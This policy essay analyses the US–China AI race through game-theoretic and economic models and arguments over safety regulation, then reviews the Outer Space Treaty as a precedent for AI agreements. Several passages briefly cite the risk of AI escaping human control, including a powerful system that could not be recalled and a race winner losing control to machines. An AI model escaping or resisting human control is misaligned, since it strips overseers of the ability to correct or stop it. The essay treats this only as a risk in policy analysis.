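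*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", which the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explains as a situation in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The Lowy article concludes that ignoring the risk is rational because the whole world shares the risk of extinction while the winner keeps the prize. But the country that creates the risk is also exposed to it, so racing toward probable extinction makes sense only if defeat seems almost as bad, or if the rival will create the same risk anyway. In the second case, a credible assurance that the rival will stop would remove that reason to race.

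Tegmark's remarks fit both games. Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI* (2024) reports that he called the development of AGI a "suicide race" whose winner would lose control to machines, and that he expected the two governments to ensure safety standards. Euronews (2024) reported that he also said the whole framing of a geopolitical arms race was wrong. If the winner does lose control, neither country gets the payoff of 4 for racing alone, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma.

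### What racing costs

Whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how dangerous a race would be and how much the winner would gain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by revising three payoffs. They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both countries race, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters think. They lower it from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone, because victory may not bring domination. They raise it from 3 to 5 when both hold back, because cooperation has further benefits.

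They give three arguments for the first step. The first is that AI poses several largely separate catastrophic risks. Even if researchers solve alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend, a dictator could still misuse AI, a frightened rival could start a war, and people could gradually surrender power to machines. The second is that many remedies are social, and societies adapt slowly. Legislatures, for example, need time to debate. The third is that a race encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

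Their remaining argument is that racing makes safety research less useful and leaves less time for it. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use if nobody can stop to act on the result without falling behind. If racing doubles the pace of development, scientists have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. This argument and the one about slow legislatures bear most directly on regulation. A law that requires testing achieves little if competition forces the government to approve systems that fail the tests.

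The second step depends on what the losing country could do. It could steal a model's weights, train its own systems on the leader's outputs, or sabotage data centers. These options make a decisive advantage less likely but do not rule it out. The third step is the most questionable, because it assumes a high payoff for cooperation when the dispute is largely about whether cooperation can work. Without that assumption, racing alone and holding back together are equally good, and a country that distrusts its rival would still race. However, the payoff for cooperation does not have to be as high as 5, since anything above 3 makes the game a stag hunt.

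Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, name three dangers of racing: being overtaken by the rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first is a weak reason not to race, since a country that holds back can also be overtaken. It mainly counts against the assumption that the United States will win.

AI could raise the risk of war in several ways. It leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis and may tempt a government to automate nuclear launches. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, each side might believe it would win a war. A state might also attack to stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would do this, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They would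 worry more if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast. They also note that a race would add to tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

Loss of control is the danger that has no precedent in earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to divert time and money from safety research, make joint research harder and encourage programmers to loosen restraints. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one determines the risk for everybody. A national government can stop its own companies from competing this way, but no higher authority can stop the United States and China. Critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Abiri (2025) coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this pattern in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*.

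Fear of a race can weaken rules even if only one side is racing, or neither is. In the late 1950s, American officials thought the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles and sped up their own program, although the United States was ahead. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction*, written soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, likewise argues that fear of falling behind in AI prevents agreements, and that the lack of agreements increases the fear and speeds up the race. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing to superintelligence, and they warn that American talk of a race could provoke it to start.

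That warning matters because the case against racing is weakest when the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, since no country is bound to race and a rival is less likely to race if the other country holds back. This seems right about what to expect, but it would do little to protect a government that held back while its rival raced anyway.

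### Hidden progress and speed limits

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an economic model published by Fudenberg and Koh in autumn 2026, considers two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause AI development at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading company's AI exceeds the safe level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When this risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is moderate, the companies may either race or pace themselves, as in a stag hunt. When it is high, only pacing is an equilibrium: the leader stops at a chosen distance beyond the safe level and waits for safety research or its competitor to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

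A newer model reverses the 2013 finding that information about rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous. If a company can hide its progress for a time, restraint becomes harder, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its competitor responds. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In the newer model, each company can react to what it sees, so openness deters cheating. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to last for years, so the newer model is the better guide to verification. The older result may still hold where there is no agreement and each side merely watches the other catch up.

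In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much a rule on speed would achieve. Three laboratories go through a "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used to make AI more capable, they take 69 months and the probability falls to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario and are not estimates, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the numbers.

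In this model, one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its competitors slow down only partly. Safety spending is also a poor substitute for a speed limit. Even if every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six American AI and chip companies promised in September 2026 to adopt safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so in the model it can reduce risk somewhat but does not slow the race. If states behave like these laboratories, rivalry may still permit rules about testing while preventing the speed limits that would help most.

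Openness could have the same effect as a speed limit. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that all would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. China's open-weight models fall well short of this ideal because companies release them after a delay and can keep the research behind them private.

Slowing down can also do harm. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model from that of using existing ones. A slower pace gives safety research more time before each new model, but the world also spends longer with each existing one. If all the danger came from using models, weak models were as dangerous as strong ones, and safety knowledge grew at the same rate whatever the pace of development, a slowdown would only prolong the exposure. These conditions are unlikely to hold for AI, which most people who worry about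 it expect to become more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

A rule that binds only the leader is a more realistic concern, especially when the leader is well ahead. In the 2013 model with enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.5 can choose a safety level of 0.5 and still win, without any rule. A safety floor that makes this team lose the race cannot reduce the risk, because even if the floor requires total safety, the rival wins with a safety level just under 0.5. People who want the United States to pull further ahead before it regulates could also cite the model's formula. Increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 would cut the risk of disaster from 80 to 20 percent with no safety rule, provided the leader used its whole lead to be careful.

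## The case for winning the race first and regulating later

Some people think the United States should avoid strict AI rules until its lead over China is safe, because a large lead would let it slow down and be careful, which it may feel unable to do with a narrow one. President Trump took this position on a visit to Ireland in September 2026. He accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no details, and said that winning would help with the risks, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed.

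Vice President J.D. Vance told delegates at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had not come to discuss AI safety. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, as Nover (2025) reports in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. In June 2026, David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation, according to Moriarty (2026) in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

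People can want the US to lead in AI without wanting fewer rules at home. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, but not for weaker safety rules. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the measures it proposes, because they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

### What a lead is good for

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave one of the fullest versions of the argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI to speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months could decide the military balance. During that process, developers might need to stop for perhaps six months to make sure they can control their systems. A country with a two-year lead could do so and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months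 behind, so it would probably keep racing. The current American lead is about four to eight months, so a six-month stop would leave the United States between two months behind and two months ahead.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to regulation, expecting governments to avoid regulating AI when the race is close. It thinks stricter export controls and an end to distillation could give the United States a 12- to 24-month lead by 2028, which would give democracies time to set the rules.

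The leader's rules may also spread. Aschenbrenner proposes that once the United States is clearly winning, it offer China a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the technology's spread. He compares this to the US offer of help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation. But the United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with its main rival, the Soviet Union, almost 20 years after losing its nuclear monopoly.

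A losing China might also attack while it still could instead of signing an agreement, since superintelligence could, in Aschenbrenner's view, let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear forces. He sees this danger and hopes an early offer would avert it.

Another argument for a lead is that it would keep dictatorships from getting the most advanced AI first, which holds even if the leader never slows down. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. AI systems could do much of their work, and Aschenbrenner fears that this would make a dictatorship permanent. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities already use facial recognition and monitor communications to control the population. It adds that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first access to its hacking abilities.

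This is a good reason not to want China to lead, but a reason to oppose American safety rules only if those rules would change who leads. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* also objects that presenting AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous race Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

### Why an agreement might bind only one side

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty binding both countries would be worse for the US than American rules that China does not follow. American courts would enforce the treaty against American companies, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. China is also behind in models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows the US while its own development continues.

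In the racing model, the trailing country had little reason to accept a common rule, but Dodge and Hochberg think China would welcome one because they assume it would cheat. Their argument therefore depends heavily on verification, which they consider almost impossible because the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find nothing different. (A note to the article says that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that makes this point.) Dodge and Hochberg also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance.

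Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" for a different reason. The nuclear cuts of the 1980s were stable because each side kept thousands of weapons, so a secret program to build more would have gained little. In AI, a secret program could gain a decisive advantage if a lead of a few months is enough. This is a serious objection to a treaty that tries to stop all progress near superintelligence, but a much weaker one to an agreement to test models for biological risks, because cheating on that agreement would not win the race.

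Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent, and develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that American control over these inputs could last five to ten years, but they also describe how badly the current controls leak. In 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking such chips through cloud services. Denial therefore needs verification too, and if Washington could track chips well enough to stop smuggling, it could also more easily check compliance with a limit on computing power.

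### How long a lead lasts

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are in a race, then asks whether dropping safety rules would help anyone win it. He argues that the case for dropping them rests on three assumptions: the lead will last, regulation slows innovation enough to matter, and getting there first adds more security than rushing takes away. He thinks all three are false, though the case would fail if any one of them were.

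His measurements of the gap end in February 2025, when it seemed to be closing fast. It has not closed, and the current lead of four to eight months is close to the average for 2023 to 2025. Such a lead is useful to an army or an intelligence service, but it leaves little time for caution because a single long pause would use it up.

Abiri gives several reasons why advantages spread. The price of running a model of a given ability fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Many companies publish their models, hackers steal secrets, and researchers take what they know to new employers. In 2022, 47 percent of top AI researchers had studied in China as undergraduates.

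But falling costs also help the leader, and a company with more chips can run more experiments to find the next improvement. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have kept up through smuggled chips, data centers abroad and distillation. If so, the lead could grow, as Ahmed also suggested in November, and Abiri is too confident that no lead can last. But the lead would depend on chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, neither of which requires the United States to give up safety rules.

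### How much rules slow a country down

Most of Abiri's evidence that regulation does little to hold companies back comes from industries other than AI. The "sandbox" run by Britain's financial regulator, in which companies try out new products under supervision, cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. After reforms that began in 1992, the median time that American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. California's rules on zero-emission cars helped Tesla grow.

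These examples only weakly support his claim. The sandbox and the drug reforms show that some forms of regulation are faster than others, but a 9.9-month review would still use up the whole American lead in AI. The car rules created demand for a new product, which a safety test does not do. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 percent of institutional investors said clear regulation was the main thing that would help the market grow, but that market was digital assets, not AI. He admits that badly designed rules can be expensive: the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

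His best evidence is from China, which has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while regulators assessed it. Chinese companies clearly face constraints when they develop AI. But six months is close to the whole American lead, so the example also shows that a licensing rule can greatly slow a company down.

Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules directly in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His calculation has four steps:

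1. The United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years.
2. The main American safety bills would require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for abilities that could cause mass casualties and report dangerous results. From the budgets of two nonprofits that run similar tests, he estimates that testing would cost a company $25 million.
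3. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent.
4. Outside audits and checks on the location of chips might add another 1 percent.

If training costs rise by 2 percent, the United States can train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of ten times. Alexander does not convert his figures into time, but this can be done by assuming that each doubling of computing power adds the same number of months to the lead. A rule that raises costs by a fraction c then shortens the lead by a fraction log(1 + c)/log(10). The last column of the table applies this formula to an eight-month lead.

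| Added cost of training | Remaining advantage in computing power | Share of lead lost | Time lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 9.8 times | 0.9% | 2 days |
| 10% | 9.1 times | 4% | 10 days |
| 100% | 5 times | 30% | 2.4 months |

The second row shows the effect if Alexander's 1 percent is ten times too low. The third shows the effect of ten such rules together, which he accepts could tip a close race. Even then, the United States would keep most of its lead.

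Rules that make companies wait are different, because the main loss is time. A compulsory three-month review before each release shortens the American lead in released models by three months, however little the review costs, although companies could keep training the next model in the meantime. A pause in training that binds only American companies shortens the lead by the full length of the pause. Alexander replies that most people who want a pause want China to join it. He concedes that even a joint pause might favor China, which could keep improving its chips while neither country trained new models.

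Governments can also impose large costs without passing a law. Dodge and Hochberg report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company withdrew them from public release. Alexander's estimate does not include such costs.

He worries more about rules for everyday users of AI, such as Colorado's requirement that institutions assess their decision-making systems every year for discrimination. China hopes to make up for its weaker models by putting them into factories, schools and drones sooner, so rules that discourage adoption may hurt the United States more than tests of frontier models would.

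Chip sales could matter far more than either. Alexander cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling advanced chips to China would cut the American advantage in computing power from 10–30 times to about two times. By the formula above, a fall from ten to two would erase 70 percent of the lead. Alexander notes that Sacks opposed safety rules because of the race with China while trying to loosen chip export limits.

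### Whether speed brings security

Abiri tests his third assumption over three periods. In the near term, he worries about forgery and fraud. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly lowered share prices. Labels that show where an image came from would help, but he thinks companies will not adopt them widely unless the law requires it. Within a few years, AI might help people with little training make biological weapons, so he wants AI companies to test their models and DNA suppliers to screen orders. In the long term, he fears that nobody could recall a powerful AI system that had escaped human control.

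Alexander's most persuasive point is that a fast but careless leader may lose its lead. If a rival country's spies steal the weights of the best model, that country gets the model without paying to develop it. Aschenbrenner likewise wrote in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and that stolen algorithms would wipe out much of the American advantage. Alexander points out that a California safety law already requires large developers to report how they protect their weights. Some safety rules could therefore lengthen the lead.

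Abiri mostly compares a regulated America with an unregulated one, which weakens this part of his case. He says much less about the comparison that matters to people who want to win first, between an American lead and a Chinese one. American labeling rules would not bind someone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model. For the long term, he relies partly on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, which can show how a race might go wrong but not how likely that is. He shows that abandoning all safety rules would be reckless, but a supporter of winning first could accept this, keep the rules on DNA orders and the security of model weights, and still oppose long reviews before release.

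### Whether the leader would stop

Both sides can accept that a lead makes the world safer if the leader uses it to be more cautious, but they disagree about whether the leader would. Some evidence suggests it might. Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). At the time, the American lead was well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic had hoped for. However, a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown until the slowdown begins.

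The evidence from politicians is less encouraging. Sacks opposed strict rules because the lead was small. ChinaTechNews reported that when a journalist asked Trump about slowing down or regulating, he replied that the United States was ahead and "I want to keep it that way". If any lead, small or large, is a reason to delay rules, the rules will never come. Garekar expects no major safety law or global cooperation before a serious incident. In 2023, Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* argued that the American lead was already large enough to allow regulation. It quoted Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, who preferred to wait "until something bad happens".

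Biden's executive order shows that a leading country can adopt some rules, though not that it will keep them.

Stopping is harder because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are racing one another as well as China. If OpenAI stopped for six months, Google could overtake it, even if every Chinese company were two years behind. To use a national lead to work on safety, the three companies would have to stop together, and they probably would not do so for long without a law that bound them all. A government that planned to stop later would therefore need to prepare that law, and the means to enforce it, during the race.

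## Did Cold War rivalry produce the law of outer space?

The United States and the Soviet Union settled the text of the Outer Space Treaty in December 1966, while both were trying to land people on the Moon and American troops were fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam. They seem to have agreed to some clauses because of their rivalry and to others in spite of it.

### From Sputnik to a treaty

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. It passed over many states and none objected, according to Buono's (2025) *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy. The lack of objections suited the US government, which wanted to photograph Soviet military sites from orbit. According to The Space Review, the historians Walter McDougall and Stephen Ambrose argued in the 1980s that the US government had approved a civilian satellite in 1955 to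 establish a right of overflight. In 1959 the UN General Assembly set up a Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, as Ford (2020) notes in *Arms Control in Outer Space*, and most of the later bargaining took place there.

The subject became more urgent on July 9, 1962, when the United States set off a 1.4-megaton hydrogen bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The Pentagon wanted to know whether such explosions could stop enemy missiles and satellites. In Hawaii the night sky turned green and then deep red, and hundreds of streetlights went out. The lasting damage was in orbit, where electrons from the blast, trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, wore out satellites' solar cells. Buono names six damaged satellites: four American, one Soviet and Britain's first. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, counts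 24 satellites that were already up or went up soon afterward, and reports damage to at least a third of them.

The United States thus suffered much of the damage from its own test. Within a month, President Kennedy was asking officials whether further tests would rule out a trip to the Moon. The 1963 test ban forbade nuclear explosions in space, but it did not forbid keeping nuclear weapons in orbit.

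Canada proposed a separate ban on orbiting bombs in spring 1962. American officials at first recommended opposing it because it did not provide for inspections. Kennedy asked whether a declaration alone might be enough, with each side monitoring the other by its own means. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that this would set a precedent for arms control without inspection and let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon in secret. Kennedy overruled them. Kaysen (1962) recorded Kennedy's approval on October 2 in a memo to the Secretary of State and other officials. Two weeks later Moscow refused, demanding that the United States first give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

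The Soviet position softened after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspections. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on them, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a ban, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). On October 17 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), which welcomed the two countries' stated intention not to station weapons of mass destruction in space. A second resolution in December set out general principles, including a ban on territorial claims.

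Neither resolution was binding. In early 1966 the Soviet probe Luna 9 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and American lawyers began to worry that people might land there before there was law to govern what they did. President Johnson proposed a treaty in May. Goldberg (1966), the US ambassador to the UN, submitted a draft, *Treaty Governing the Exploration of the Moon and Other Celestial Bodies*, in which he argued that progress in space was too fast to allow delay. The Soviet Union submitted its own draft the same day. The Soviet draft covered all of space, while the American one covered only celestial bodies. The United States quickly accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with any American plans.

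Two disputes held up the talks. The United States wanted full access at all times to any base on the Moon, and the Soviet Union would accept only reciprocal visits. The Soviet Union also wanted any country that hosted one party's satellite-tracking station to open its territory to all parties. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. In the autumn Moscow gave up its demand on tracking stations, and Washington accepted reciprocal visits with reasonable notice. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* relays Goldberg's guess that Moscow made a concession because it wanted a good atmosphere for Gromyko's coming meeting with Johnson. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on December 19, 1966, and it entered into force in October 1967.

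### What each side wanted

U.S. officials cared most about their spy satellites. A policy that the National Security Council took up in July 1962, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1962), told officials never to imply that reconnaissance from space was illegitimate or not "peaceful", and to say "observation" instead of "reconnaissance" in public. The Soviet Union had long called overhead spying a violation of sovereignty, but it had dropped the objection by summer 1963, partly because its own spy satellites were proving useful. Buono considers this tacit consent the biggest gain for the United States. Banning only bombs, rather than all military satellites, let both countries go on spying.

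Both also wanted to avoid paying for another arms race. In 1963 a committee of 20 officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, NASA and other agencies advised against putting weapons of mass destruction in orbit as long as the Soviet Union held back. Its report, the U.S. State Department's *Planning Implications for National Security of Outer Space in the 1970s*, cited the "new risks and costs" of such a competition. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency expected those costs to multiply, because if one side put bombs in orbit, the other would build weapons to shoot them down, the first would modify its bombs to evade those weapons, and so on.

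The ban on claiming territory had a different rationale. In 1966 nobody knew who would reach the Moon first. A country that expected to win might have wanted the right to claim land there, but one that was unsure had good reason to give it up if its rival did too. This is the clause where close competition most plausibly helped, and it might have been much harder to agree on after one side had landed.

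Poorer countries shaped the treaty too, mostly where the great powers had to give up little. The promise that exploration would benefit all countries was originally in the preamble, and Brazil got it moved into the first article. India failed to get conventional weapons in space banned as well.

### What Article IV bans

Article IV, the treaty's arms control provision, bars states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, installing them on celestial bodies or stationing them in space in any other way (text published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator). Stricter rules apply to the Moon and other celestial bodies, which states may use only for peaceful purposes.

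| | In Earth orbit | On the Moon and other celestial bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction | Banned | Banned |
| Testing conventional weapons | Not banned | Banned |
| Military bases and maneuvers | Not banned | Banned |
| Military personnel doing scientific work | Not banned | Expressly allowed |
| Visits by other parties to check | No right | Yes, with notice and on a basis of reciprocity |

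Article IV does not prohibit spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit or weapons fired at satellites from the ground. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* points out that it also does not prohibit ballistic missiles that pass through space on their way to a target, even with nuclear warheads. Article IV limits only the Moon and other celestial bodies to "exclusively" peaceful use, which is hard to reconcile with some analysts' argument that the treaty's repeated references to peaceful purposes forbid every kind of weapon in space. Neither superpower behaved as if the treaty banned all such weapons.

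### Checking compliance

The Outer Space Treaty provides for inspections of bases on the Moon, none of which have been built, but not of satellites. American senators noticed this gap in 1967. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit without being caught. He argued that so few would pose no significant threat, since bombs in orbit were less effective than missiles on land or in submarines. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expected the United States to increase its satellite surveillance to watch for cheating. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0.

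Vance's reasoning fits the argument from fear, in which an agreement is worthwhile if (1 − p)h exceeds g, where p is the chance that the rival cheats, h is the harm from the rival's weapon, and g is the gain from one's own. In the earlier example, h was 10 and g was 6, so a 40 percent chance of cheating was enough to make the agreement not worthwhile. If h stays at 10 but g is 0.5, the agreement is worthwhile at any chance of cheating below 95 percent. Both sides could tolerate weak verification for orbital bombs because neither thought it was giving up much.

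The Soviet Union tested the limits of the treaty's text almost at once with its fractional orbital bombardment system, a heavy missile that would enter orbit, brake before completing a full circle and drop its warhead on a target. The missile could fly over the South Pole and approach the United States from behind its north-facing early-warning radars. Its first fully successful test came two days before the signing ceremony.

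Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told reporters in November 1967 that the system did not violate Article IV because it never made a complete orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department thought it was a clear violation. McNamara's reading is generous, since the text forbids placing a nuclear weapon "in orbit" and sets no minimum number of orbits. A better defense is that the test missiles carried no nuclear warheads. The National Security Council staff also had a practical reason to stay quiet, since they feared that an accusation they could not prove would discredit the treaty.

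The Soviet Union stopped testing the system in 1971. Buono cites a 1991 Russian military report that attributes the slowdown to America's lack of an effective missile defense, so the Soviet Union had little need for a way around one. The treaty may also have contributed, but the end of testing is poor evidence that it did.

### Did the rivalry cause the treaty?

Both timing and motive support the view that Cold War rivalry produced the law of outer space. The rivalry began long before the treaty, and in memoranda from 1962 and 1963, American officials assessed what the Soviet Union might put in orbit and what it might learn about American satellites. Many of these memoranda were secret, so the officials were not writing to impress the public. But rivalry was not the only influence. The American nuclear tests of 1962 had provoked protests from London to Tokyo, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk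 wanted a quick agreement partly to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite Vietnam.

The rivalry mattered more to some clauses than to others. Without an enemy to threaten, neither country would have had much reason to put a bomb in orbit, so the rivalry created the danger as well as the rule against it. The general principles might have come anyway. Lawyers had been writing about space since 1910, and in 1959 twelve countries agreed to ban weapons tests and new territorial claims in Antarctica. Both superpowers were among the twelve, however, so Antarctica is not a clear example of law made without rivalry. Without a race to the Moon, states would probably have taken longer to agree on principles for space.

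Historians who doubt the treaty's importance say that its parties gave up only what they did not want. McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space free of weapons. The political scientist Everett Dolman saw it as a maneuver that gave the United States more time. Considerable evidence supports them. In 1955 the National Security Council judged that satellites would always be a poor way to bomb the Earth, and in September 1962 the deputy secretary of defense said publicly that orbiting nuclear weapons was not a rational strategy. If a weapon costs more than it is worth, g is negative, and a state will forgo it with or without a treaty.

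But neither side was sure that the weapon would stay worthless. The Joint Chiefs thought orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and at sea, and the Soviet Union had begun designing its fractional system in 1961. In the 1963 report, 20 officials foresaw no useful orbital weapon, but they wanted to reconsider if one appeared that would radically favor the United States, "so long as there were no binding international agreement prohibiting it". They evidently expected a treaty to make a difference, and the United States accepted one four years later.

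The skeptics are therefore right about what the two countries wanted in 1967, but they are too quick to conclude that the treaty did nothing, because each country gave up the right to change its mind. The historian Hal Brands also credits the treaty with helping to create the atmosphere for later nuclear agreements, which is plausible but harder to show. On the last part of the test, the treaty was binding, and Cotterell notes that no country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit. That is a good record, though for most of the period neither superpower had a strong reason to break the rule.

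### The treaty as a model for AI

The space treaty is hard to separate from the nuclear arms race. Its most important military clause is about nuclear weapons, and the officials who prepared it were thinking about missiles and spy satellites. Harding prefers the treaty to the arms race as a model for AI, and she warns in BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding* that talk of an AI arms race is making one happen. She also stresses the importance of leaders who care about global health and prosperity as well as national success. Kennedy spoke that way in public, but his order to review the space negotiations, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *A Separate Arms Control Measure for Outer Space*, began with the importance of satellite reconnaissance to national security.

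The history better supports her point about the value of a limited text. The United States got a ban on orbital bombs by dropping its demand for inspections, and India's demand that the treaty also cover conventional weapons could well have prevented agreement.

Timing is a more serious problem for the comparison. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that algorithms, unlike the rockets of the 1960s, are already everywhere. The space powers banned a weapon that neither had deployed and that both considered inferior to their existing weapons. Companies in the United States and China already sell frontier AI models, and both governments want them. The closest equivalent would be a ban on a particular use of AI, agreed before either government finds that use attractive. CNAS counts space exploration as a rare area of Soviet-American cooperation but sees little prospect of similar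 US–China cooperation on AI.

### The suspected Russian weapon

The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit may now face its first real test. In 2024 the United States alleged that Russia was developing a satellite to carry one, and that April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution, drafted by the United States and Japan, that would have reaffirmed Article IV. The US Defense Intelligence Agency repeated the charge in a new report, according to David (2026), in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*. On November 23, 2026, German media reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. German officials declined to confirm this, as Cook (2026) reports in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*

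Russia denies the reports and says it strictly observes the treaty. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear weapons, said he saw no evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). The intelligence behind the reports is secret, so outsiders cannot verify them. If the reports are right, launching the weapon would break the treaty even if it never exploded.

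Such a weapon would also undo the reasoning that made the ban easy to accept. Officials in the 1960s thought nuclear weapons in orbit were a poor way to hit the ground. The suspected Russian weapon would be aimed at other satellites, and Starfish Prime showed how much damage one nuclear explosion can do to them. About 15,800 working satellites are in orbit today, many of them American. Russian planners see destroying American satellites as part of fighting a nuclear war, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026). So Russia may now have a reason, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1967, to want a nuclear weapon in orbit, and Vance's assurance that a few undetected bombs would hardly matter no longer holds.

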